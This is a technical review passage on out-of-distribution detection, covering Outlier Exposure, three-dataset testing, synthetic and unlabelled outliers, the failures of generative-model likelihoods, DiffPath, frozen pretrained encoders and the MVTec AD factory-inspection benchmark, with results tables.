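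The number of examples it needs depends on how widely the normal data spread. If normal numbers lie between 0 and 10 and τ is just over 0.5, we can divide the range into 20 stretches of length 0.5, and one example in a stretch covers all of it. With n examples, the expected share of normal inputs in stretches without an example is at most 20/(2.718 × n), so about 150 examples keep it below 5%, even if inputs fall in some stretches much more often than in others. A range of 0 to 1,000 would take about 15,000 examples, and no fixed number is enough for every possible range. Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable when we can name a sufficient number in advance, and non-uniformly learnable when the learner eventually succeeds but the number depends on the unknown data. Extra dimensions also raise the number steeply. Ten measurements, each between 0 and 10, give about ten trillion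 cells of the same width, though real data usually occupy only a small part of such a space.

Knowing the shape of the normal data can make up for the lack of a gap between normal and abnormal data. If normal numbers fill one unbroken interval and abnormal numbers lie outside it, the learner can accept everything between its smallest and largest examples. With n examples, on average at most 2/(n + 1) of new normal numbers fall outside that range, so 39 examples are enough for an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In two dimensions, the equivalent is to accept everything inside the smallest shape without dents that encloses the examples, but this can fail badly. If nearly all normal points lie on a circle, the shape around any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new normal point falls outside it.

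These are worst-case results, so they don't conflict with the high scores that many detectors reach on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap. Normal data alone cannot confirm the properties that concern abnormal data, but examples of abnormal data can provide some evidence.

### Outlier Exposure

The best-known way of training on borrowed outliers is Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. It starts with a trained classifier and continues training on a mixture of normal examples and outliers. The classifier learns to give normal examples their correct class, as before, and to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees an outlier. Write f_c(x) for the probability it gives class c for input x, and y for the correct class. The loss is

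the average of −log f_y(x) over normal examples + λ × the average of H(x′) over outliers,

where, for k classes,

H(x′) = −(1/k) × the sum of log f_c(x′) over all classes.

H is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, H is about 4.15 if the classifier gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others, and 2.30 if it gives each class 10%. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector uses only the probability of the top answer, so developers can discard the outliers and store only the network and a threshold.

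For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection taken from the web, after Hendrycks and colleagues had removed all pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images they used about 22,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, minus the standard 1,000 classes. For text they used sentences from Wikipedia. They tested on abnormal collections that they had not used for training, with these average results:

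| Normal data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Photographs of places | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
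| Questions sorted by type | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of abnormal images or 90% of abnormal texts. The networks were small by present standards, but the gains were large on nearly every task.

Outliers also helped a different kind of detector, which estimates how probable an image is. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned house numbers a higher probability than the photographs, so its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%. Training on outliers raised this to 75.8%. The model was trained on 50,000 normal images, so a shortage of normal data is unlikely to explain the initial low score.

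The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. Training on normal images with added noise did not teach the network to recognise new kinds of abnormal image, because it memorised the noise pattern. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the reverse, exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision–recall curve, which takes the rarity of abnormal inputs into account, was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30, and barely rose after that. Variety mattered more than size, since 50,000 of the 80 million web images worked almost as well as a larger sample.

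Training on outliers that differ too obviously from the normal data can also teach a detector to rely on superficial cues that other abnormal data might lack. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the normal text more closely. But outliers close to the normal data do not always improve detection. Giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest abnormal images and slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

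### Testing on a third dataset

Borrowed outliers help only if what the detector learns from them also applies to the abnormal inputs it later receives. A few months before Outlier Exposure appeared, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that the usual tests could not show this. Researchers often tuned a detector on one collection of abnormal images and then tested it on other images from the same collection, so it could score well by learning to recognise that collection.

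Their alternative, OD-test, uses three datasets. For example, the normal data might be handwritten digits, and the outliers for training or tuning might be pictures of clothing. The final test uses digits the detector has not seen and images from a third dataset, such as photographs of animals and vehicles. The procedure repeats this for every compatible combination of datasets and averages the accuracy. Each test contains equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

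Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such tests for each method. A network trained to separate the normal data from one outlier dataset was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third was 68%. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that no outlier dataset, however large, can include every kind of abnormal input.

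This objection is serious for training on a single narrow dataset but weaker for Outlier Exposure, which uses far more varied outliers and which Hendrycks and colleagues also tested on new collections. Some of these tests were demanding. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to ordinary web photographs became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Other tests may have been easier than they seem. A huge web collection probably contains many scenes and textures, so test sets of these contain new images but not necessarily new kinds of image. By contrast, a medical scanner or a factory camera may produce abnormal images that resemble nothing on the web.

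### Tuning without borrowed outliers

Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of outliers can matter a great deal even for tuning, which adjusts a few settings instead of all a network's weights. They compared three sources of outliers that don't need to be collected: images of random noise, normal images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier, and classes withheld from the training data. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors after tuning on each source. The ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, and iNaturalist is a collection of nature photographs.

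| Detector | Settings | Normal data | Abnormal data | Noise | Altered images | Hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| VRA | 3 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| PLF | 7 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 63.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| VRA | 3 | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 92.3% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
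| PLF | 7 | ImageNet | iNaturalist | 93.7% | 91.6% | 94.4% |

VRA and PLF reshape the values inside the network before scoring an input. VRA sets low values to zero, raises intermediate ones and caps high ones, while PLF uses a more flexible curve. Mondal and colleagues suggest that tuning on noise sometimes works badly because a detector with more settings can adapt too closely to its tuning data. But the nearest-neighbour detector has only one setting, and tuning it on noise made its result on iNaturalist 22 percentage points worse.

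The hidden-class method retrains the network many times without the hidden classes, varying at random which classes it hides and also how many. It then tunes the detector in three steps:

1. For each number of hidden classes, find the detector settings that best separate the hidden classes from the others, on average over the random choices.
2. Draw fresh samples from the same classes, and use them to decide which number of hidden classes gave the best settings.
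3. Apply those settings to the original network, which has learned every class.

Hidden classes worked best overall for VRA and PLF. On the CIFAR tests, they gave each of these detectors its highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons. For detectors with a single setting, no source of outliers was consistently best.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on the real outliers that a standard benchmark, OpenOOD, supplies. Tuning on hidden classes instead lowered AUROC by at most 3.4 points and sometimes raised it. On the two ImageNet tasks, hidden classes matched or improved on the benchmark's outliers for four of the five detectors in each task when the test images were near-OOD, but did worse for all five when they were far-OOD. This makes sense because the hidden classes come from the same collection as the normal ones and differ from them only in subject matter. The benchmark's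 outliers also had an advantage that OD-test would not allow, since for ImageNet they came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets.

Instead of borrowing outliers, the method assumes that future abnormal inputs will resemble the classes hidden during training. It also assumes that the best settings for the retrained networks suit the original. It requires a labelled training set with several classes, so it would not work for a factory that has only one kind of normal part. The repeated training also takes considerable computation. The ImageNet experiments used 30 combinations of hidden classes for each type of network, and Mondal and colleagues warn that large language models would need a lot of computing power to train repeatedly.

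### Generated outliers

Generating outliers avoids retraining the main network many times. Early attempts with images gave modest results. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trained a generator to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, these images raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real web images raised it to 97.2%. Image generators were much weaker in 2018, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

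Later methods use diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise and can follow guidance about what it should contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method by Kwon and colleagues (2023). It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find and erase the parts of a training image that show the normal class. A diffusion model then fills the gap with something else that blends into the background. Since the background stays the same, the detector has to learn from the object itself. The developer no longer collects outliers, but the method assumes that CLIP can locate the normal object and that the diffusion model's replacements resemble the abnormal objects the detector will encounter. Both assumptions are doubtful for specialised images that were rare in the two models' training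 data.

For text, Abbas and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, write the outliers. To produce near-OOD text, they put examples of the normal data in the prompt and asked for text from the same domain but a different class. For far-OOD text, they had the model write a few examples from another domain, then used those to guide the rest. After removing repetitive or poor-quality text, they fine-tuned a smaller language model to sort inputs into acceptable, unacceptable and out-of-distribution.

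They tested this on nine pairs of normal and abnormal data. In eight pairs, the normal data were either online comments labelled for toxicity or chatbot conversations about unethical but non-violent behaviour. The table gives the share of abnormal texts the detector accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones. Its last column gives the best result among four scores computed from a classifier trained without outliers.

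| Normal text | Abnormal text | Real outliers | Synthetic outliers | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 0.1% | 10.2% | 61.9% |
| Online comments | Machine-written toxic text | 4.8% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
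| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0% | 55.8% | 89.7% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6% | 66.4% | 91.7% |

In the ninth pair, the normal data were general chat and the abnormal data were maths and coding tasks. Detection accuracy was 94.8% with synthetic outliers and 95.2% with real ones.

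Synthetic outliers were therefore as good as real ones when the abnormal text was plainly different, but much less reliable when it was another category of harmful conversation. In the pair with sexual content, drugs and weapons, the detector accepted more than half of the abnormal texts. Adding the third class also lowered its accuracy on normal texts from 83.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy fell with real outliers too, to 73.5%, so the similarity of the data caused much of the difficulty.

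The results for maths and programming also depend on someone having anticipated those subjects. Abbas and colleagues generated outliers to imitate the kind of abnormal text in each test, so their method requires a good guess about what will arrive, though it needs no collected examples. In another experiment, closer to OD-test, a detector trained on synthetic toxic text and synthetic maths problems caught every programming problem at the same threshold, although its training data contained none. That is encouraging, but programming problems resemble maths problems far more than they resemble online comments. A test on a subject unlike any of the detector's synthetic outliers would be more informative.

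### Unlabelled data from deployment

A system in use receives real abnormal inputs mixed with normal ones. If a detector could learn from this mixture, nobody would have to guess what abnormal inputs look like. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extract likely outliers from such data without labelling them by hand.

Their method uses gradients, which describe how a network's weights would have to change to fit a given input better. It first trains a classifier on labelled normal data and averages the gradients of those examples. It then computes a gradient for each unlabelled input, using the classifier's prediction as the label, and takes the median of each gradient component across these inputs. Abnormal inputs pull this median away from the normal average. The method repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings the median closest to that average, until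 further removals make little difference. It treats the removed inputs as outliers and trains a detector to separate them from the labelled normal data.

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the resulting detector accepted an average of 5.4% of abnormal images at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. Outlier Exposure using the same mixture accepted 14.3%, and WOODS, an earlier method for unlabelled data, accepted 6.7%. The best detector trained on normal data alone accepted 42.8%. A sample of the actual abnormal inputs can therefore greatly improve detection, even when it is mixed with normal ones.

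The main experiments made the problem easier than usual, though. Half of the unlabelled images were abnormal, and these came from the same collection as the abnormal test images. Abbas and colleagues also chose the method's settings to maximise OOD detection, which requires labelled outliers. They report that the method also beat the alternatives on kinds of outlier missing from the unlabelled mixture, which is closer to what OD-test requires.

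The theoretical guarantees also depend on π, the proportion of abnormal inputs in the mixture. For an ideal version of the filter, the bound on the share of normal inputs wrongly removed includes the term π/(1 − π), and the bound on the share of abnormal inputs left behind includes (1 − π)/(2π). The first term reaches 100% when π is one half, as in the main experiments, and the second when π falls to one third. Since a bound of 100% or more guarantees nothing, both bounds are informative only if between a third and a half of the data are abnormal.

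Most systems probably receive far fewer abnormal inputs than that. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are abnormal. The smallest number Abbas and colleagues considered removing per round was 4,000, so even if the first round found all 100 abnormal inputs, it would also remove 3,900 normal ones. A user could remove fewer, but choosing how many requires some idea of how common abnormal inputs are. The method also cannot protect a system before it has collected this data, and it assumes that later abnormal inputs will resemble those already received.

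## One pretrained model shared across tasks

Most of the detectors described so far rely on a network trained for the task, and training it takes far more data than a stored sample of embeddings. Reusing one general model for every task would avoid the need for that data. Researchers working on generative models began by training a new model for every normal dataset and came to this idea late.

### Why low likelihood is a poor sign of abnormality

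A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many such models also assign a likelihood p(x) to any input x. For images, this is a probability density, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is around x. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training such a model on normal data and flagging inputs with a low likelihood. The method needs no labels or abnormal examples.

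*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with Glow, a model that converts images into random noise by reversible steps, trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The paper measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 photographs held out of training needed 3.46 bits per dimension on average, while images of house numbers from SVHN, which the model had not been trained on, needed 2.39. Over a whole image the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model typically assigned an SVHN image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

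The same reversal occurred with other datasets and with two other kinds of generative model. A model trained on clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and a model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Overfitting does not explain the reversal, because the training photographs took nearly as many bits to encode as new ones, and the reversal was present throughout training. It also went in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

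Newer generative models have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) used the likelihood from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers. The AUROC was 9.1%, far below chance. Reversing the score would raise this to 90.9%, but it would lower the AUROC from 57.4% to 42.6% for faces and from 60.9% to 39.1% for textures, both below chance. Someone would need to know which abnormal images to expect before deciding whether to reverse the score.

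### The typical set

One explanation is that a model rarely generates the inputs to which it assigns the highest likelihood. Suppose a model is a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, centred on a plain grey image, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Its density is highest at the grey image, but nearly all of its samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about e^1,536. This happens because there is so much more space at that distance that it outweighs the lower density.

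The region where the samples land is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs outside it, whether their likelihood is too low or too high. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and flags the batch when

| (average of −log p(x) over the batch) − H | > ε,

where H is the value of −log p(x) that the model produces on average. H could come from the model's own samples, which would need no stored data, but the average over the training images worked markedly better. The threshold ε comes from drawing many batches of held-out normal images and measuring how far they stray from H. The test therefore uses normal data to train the model, to compute H and to set ε.

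With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of normal batches. It did much worse on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100, catching only about 20% of batches even at 150 images each. A model trained on faces failed completely on CIFAR photographs. Their likelihoods almost coincided with those of new faces, so no threshold on likelihood could separate the two groups.

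Typicality is a disputed explanation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the theory is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as data whose components are independent. One proposed remedy is to convert each image to the model's internal noise, where the bell-curve argument should hold exactly, and check its distance from the centre. But the model must then match the true distribution closely, which may be far harder than generating plausible pictures. The 2019 experiments fit this objection. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the distance check caught only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images, while the likelihood test caught all of them.

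### Density depends on how the data are represented

A better generative model does not guarantee a solution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model can rank inputs badly, because a density changes when the same inputs are described in different units or coordinates.

Suppose the normal inputs are squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The density is then 0.1 for every side length, so no square looks more unusual than another. Now describe the same squares by their area. If f converts one description into the other, the new density is

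p(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) measures how much f stretches the scale around x. Area is the square of the side, so f′(x) is twice the side. A square with side 1 has a density of 0.1/2 = 0.05, and one with side 9 has a density of 0.1/18 ≈ 0.006. The larger square now looks nine times as unusual, although neither the squares nor their frequencies have changed.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that for practically any ranking of inputs, the data can be reversibly re-encoded so that the density produces that ranking. One re-encoding makes the density constant, so neither low likelihood nor the typical-set test can tell any inputs apart. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

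Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few people would re-encode their data to defeat a detector. Still, every image reaches the detector through some camera, colour scale and resolution, and nobody chose these to make density a good measure of abnormality. If an encoding works well, its success depends on an assumption about which differences matter, which the density model alone cannot supply.

Dividing p(x) by a second density q(x) removes the dependence on encoding, because re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor. The result is the inverse of the Neyman–Pearson ratio, so q has to be an explicit guess about what abnormal inputs look like.

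Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built q from altered normal data. They wanted to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria, and a generative model's likelihood gave an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C, which says little about whether the bacterium is a known one. They therefore trained a second, "background" model on the same sequences after replacing some letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroyed the patterns specific to known bacteria and was meant to leave the general statistics. The score is

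log p(x) − log q(x),

so whatever both models capture equally well cancels out. (Ratios between two language models, used for chatbots, rely on the same cancellation.)

The ratio also improved detection for images, but not reliably. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) lists an AUROC of 93.0% for it on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues had used a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. For the ratio computed with Glow, Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 6.4% on the same task. The method also needs two generative models for every normal dataset. Ren and colleagues chose the share of replaced values using a small set of real or simulated outliers.

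### DiffPath: one diffusion model for several datasets

Heng and colleagues wanted to avoid training any model for a new task. Their method, DiffPath, uses a single diffusion model and ignores its likelihoods. At each step of generating a picture, a diffusion model predicts the noise that remains in it. DiffPath runs the process in the other direction:

1. Start with the image to be tested and move it towards pure noise in ten steps. At each step the model predicts the noise, and the prediction determines the next point on the path.
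2. Record the predictions. They give the path's rate of change, meaning how far and in which direction the image moves at each step.
3. Subtract each prediction from the next and divide by the time between them. This approximates the path's curvature.
4. Summarise the whole path in six numbers: the sums of the first, second and third powers of the rate of change, and the same three sums for the curvature.
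5. Repeat this for every image in the normal training set, and fit a density to the results. Flag a new image if its six numbers fall where that density is low.

A simple case shows why the path might reveal where an image came from. If images form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred at a point a, and the noise is centred on zero, the path's speed at time t is ‖a‖e^(−t), where ‖a‖ is the distance from a to zero. Images from a more distant cloud have further to travel, so they move faster.

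The example also shows that two clouds on opposite sides of zero can be far apart and still have paths of equal speed. An early version of DiffPath that used only the overall size of the curvature had this problem and could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives, with an AUROC of 50.0%. The six-number version includes first and third powers, which preserve the difference between positive and negative values, and it raised the AUROC to 99.4%.

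Heng and colleagues also proved that the difference between two distributions equals a weighted sum of the differences between their models' noise predictions along the path from data to noise. The theorem assumes a separate, accurate model for each distribution, so it motivates DiffPath but doesn't justify using one model for all distributions. The evidence for sharing a model is experimental. A model trained on ImageNet turned images of house numbers and faces into something close to pure noise, although it was trained on neither collection.

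DiffPath was tested on twelve pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10, house numbers and the celebrity faces of CelebA used in turn as normal data. The table compares it with methods that train a diffusion model for each normal dataset. MSMA, by Mahmood and colleagues, uses noise predictions at several noise levels. LMD hides parts of an image and checks how well the model fills them in.

| Method | Training data | Average AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Model runs per image |
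|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Each normal dataset | 68.9% | 9.1% | 52.1% | 1,000 |
| LMD | Each normal dataset | 86.5% | 99.2% | 60.4% | 10,000 |
| MSMA | Each normal dataset | 94.5% | 95.7% | 61.5% | 10 |
| DiffPath | ImageNet only | 85.0% | 85.6% | 58.0% | 10 |
| DiffPath | CelebA only | 93.1% | 91.0% | 59.0% | 10 |

Across all twelve pairs, DiffPath with the CelebA model averages within 1.4 percentage points of MSMA, but six of those pairs include CelebA, which the model was trained on. On the other six, the average is 88.3% for the CelebA model, 85.7% for the ImageNet model and 91.8% for MSMA. Sharing a model therefore lowers accuracy somewhat more than the overall average suggests.

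Heng and colleagues found that careless image resizing could hide a much larger loss in performance. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so resizing both to the ImageNet model's input size blurred only the CIFAR-10 images. DiffPath detected this blur and separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 99.9%. When the researchers first shrank the CelebA photographs to CIFAR-10's size, so that both sets were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 50.2%.

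None of the methods in the table separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well. In another near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, DiffPath's AUROC was 60.7%, while the nearest-neighbour detector, using a trained classifier's embeddings, reached 90.7%. Heng and colleagues suggest that training on class labels makes a network learn fine distinctions, whereas a generative model only has to capture the data as a whole.

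DiffPath removes the training for each task, but its algorithm still needs the normal training set to estimate the density that the six numbers are compared with. The work for a new task is mostly collecting those images. Processing them is quick: at the speed Heng and colleagues report for small images, one graphics card would take about eight minutes for 50,000. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also still applies in principle, because DiffPath flags low density in an encoding that its designers chose.

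Later work has extracted more information from the same process. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) builds on a proof that, for almost any single score, some other source of data produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. Its method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, has a diffusion model remove it, and compares the two versions by several measures, including pixel differences and texture. With ImageNet as the normal data, DISC reached an AUROC of 74.0%, against 65.3% for the best of ten standard detectors. With CIFAR-10, it reached 82.6%, slightly below the 84.2% of Mahalanobis distance. DISC still fits its detector to the features of normal images. It also has to combine its measures into one score to decide whether to flag an image, so the proof applies to that decision too. The separate measures are more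 useful for telling one kind of abnormal image from another.

### Frozen encoders

A shared model can also be non-generative, such as an encoder that turns an input into an embedding. Heng and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that the features of one non-generative network could be used for OOD detection. Encoders have since become much stronger, and many applications already run one.

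*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests how well detectors work on unmodified pretrained encoders, using 59 encoder-task pairs. Most of the image encoders belong to the DINO family, which is trained on unlabelled images. The text encoders are BERT and three sizes of the language model Qwen3. Each text input's embedding is the average of the vectors for all its tokens (word pieces).

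They compared two detectors, both fitted to unlabelled normal examples. The first is a global Mahalanobis distance, which uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all the normal data instead of a mean for each class. It treats the data as a single cloud. The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the density around each embedding and can follow a more complicated shape. It trains a small diffusion model on the normal embeddings, which takes about two minutes, and computes

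T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z).

Here s(z) is the slope of the log density at z, pointing towards denser regions, and κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves downwards at z.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. A typical sample lies about √d from the centre and gets a value near 1. A point at the centre gets 0, so the detector can flag it even though the density is highest there. Real embeddings do not follow this distribution, so ReSCOPED learns which values of T are common among the normal examples and flags the uncommon ones.

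The table gives the AUROC of both detectors with three sizes of each encoder. The image encoders are the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, and the text encoders are Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, tested here against two collections of similar images from other classes.

| Normal data | Abnormal data | Mahalanobis: small | medium | large | ReSCOPED: small | medium | large |
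|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar images | 70.7% | 79.7% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests outside its scope | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Film reviews | Other kinds of text | 93.9% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 94.9% |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 percentage points to 3.7 and then 0.5, and the leading detector changed. This row is the most informative because even the large encoder left much room for improvement, whereas two methods that both score nearly 100% are bound to look alike. With the older encoder BERT, the ranking depended on the task. ReSCOPED led on requests to an assistant by 81.5% to 79.1%, and Mahalanobis distance led on film reviews by 96.5% to 80.2%.

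Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. They compared only two detectors, so others may not converge in the same way. Of these two, Mahalanobis distance is the more practical choice with a large encoder, because it is simpler, performs just as well and requires no diffusion model.

A larger encoder did not help everywhere. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Mahalanobis distance's AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 99.7% to 99.0% and then 98.3% as DINOv3 grew. On film reviews, BERT did slightly better than the largest Qwen3 model. The clearest gains were on near-OOD inputs, where earlier general models had been weakest.

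In 2021 Fort and colleagues argued that good near-OOD detection requires fine-tuning a large encoder on labelled normal data. Their standard test used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the abnormal. ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on this test with the large DINOv3 encoder and no fine-tuning, close to the results of the fine-tuned networks.

The detectors are also fast. A language model computes the embeddings while processing a prompt, before it generates any text, so a detector can use them with little extra computation. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds with the largest Qwen3 model on a consumer graphics card. A system could therefore reject an unsuitable request or send it elsewhere before generating any of the answer. But scores for the first few words of a prompt were unstable, and became more reliable as more of the prompt arrived.

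In these cases, the detector no longer needs labels or fine-tuning, but it still needs the normal sample. That sample is now the only part of the detector that specifies the task, so a bank and a travel company using the same Qwen3 model must each collect their own requests, and collect new ones if their service changes substantially.

It is less clear how many they need. Barkley and colleagues fitted their detectors to the benchmarks' full training sets. The largest Qwen3 embeddings contain 2,560 numbers, so their covariance matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries. A company with a few hundred example requests could not estimate such a matrix well. Adding a small constant to its diagonal, as Barkley and colleagues do, makes it invertible but adds no information about how normal requests vary.

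ReSCOPED has one more setting, the amount of noise at which it evaluates the density. Barkley and colleagues chose it by testing how well the detector distinguished house numbers from faces, then used the same value for every other task, including text. Performance barely changed over a wide range of values, so the setting probably does not need to be retuned with abnormal examples for each new task.

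### What the encoders may already have learned from the benchmarks

Large encoders learn from huge collections of images and text, and the standard OOD benchmarks are public and mostly years old. Some of the test images may therefore have been in the pretraining data. Barkley and colleagues name the encoders they used but do not examine this possibility, so the extent of any overlap is unknown.

DiffPath provides some evidence of how overlap could affect detection, because Heng and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different datasets. With faces as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the abnormal data, a model trained on faces had an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on CIFAR-10. When the roles were reversed, training on CIFAR-10 gave 48.4%, no better than chance, while training on faces, now the abnormal data, gave 89.7%. Training on the abnormal images can thus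 make them much easier to detect, even when they aren't labeled as abnormal.

This affects comparisons between methods. An encoder that has learned from both datasets in a test has had something like Outlier Exposure without the labels, and the test no longer meets the OD-test requirement that the final abnormal images come from a new source. A score of 97% on CIFAR-100 might overstate how well the same encoder would detect an unfamiliar kind of image. For instance, DiffPath's diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, and its best near-OOD result, 84.5%, came from a test whose normal images were a subset of ImageNet.

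Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BERT was released before the benchmark of assistant requests, so it cannot have learned from that benchmark, yet both detectors still reached about 80% on it. The three sizes of DINOv3 share a pretraining collection, so any overlap is the same for all of them, yet the larger versions did much better on near-OOD images. They may have retained more of their training data, or they may just as well have learned better general features. For many applications, overlap would not be a problem. If a system will receive ordinary photographs, its users also benefit from an encoder that has learned from millions of photographs of cats and dogs.

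The concern is greater for inputs that rarely appear online. Testing the same encoders on private collections, or on images made after the encoders were trained, would show how much of their performance carries over. Heng and colleagues warn that models trained on natural images may not suit medical ones. They suggest adding images from the specialised field to the training data, but this would require some of the data collection that a shared model was supposed to avoid.

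## Factory inspection, where every product needs its own normal images

A shared encoder removes the need to train for each task, but a detector still needs normal examples. Collecting them can take a lot of work in factory inspection, because a factory may make hundreds of products, each with its own normal appearance. Inspection is also a near-OOD problem, because a defective screw may differ from a normal one only by a scratch that fills a tiny part of the photograph.

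### The normal images for one product

The best-known benchmark for this task is *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019). It covers 15 product categories: five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as bottles, pills and zippers. Each category has its own training set of only defect-free images, ranging from 60 for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts. Together, the test sets contain 467 normal images and 1,258 with defects. Bergmann and colleagues made 73 types of defect by hand and marked exactly where each defect is.

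The training set contains no defects because a factory tries to avoid them and can't list in advance every way a product might go wrong. Normal items are plentiful and easy to photograph, but the work adds up because it has to be repeated for every product. MVTec AD has 242 training images per category on average, and at that rate a plant with 500 products would need about 121,000. Someone also has to check that every photographed item is sound, and a new design, camera or lamp can make the old images a poor reference.

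### PatchCore's memory of normal patches

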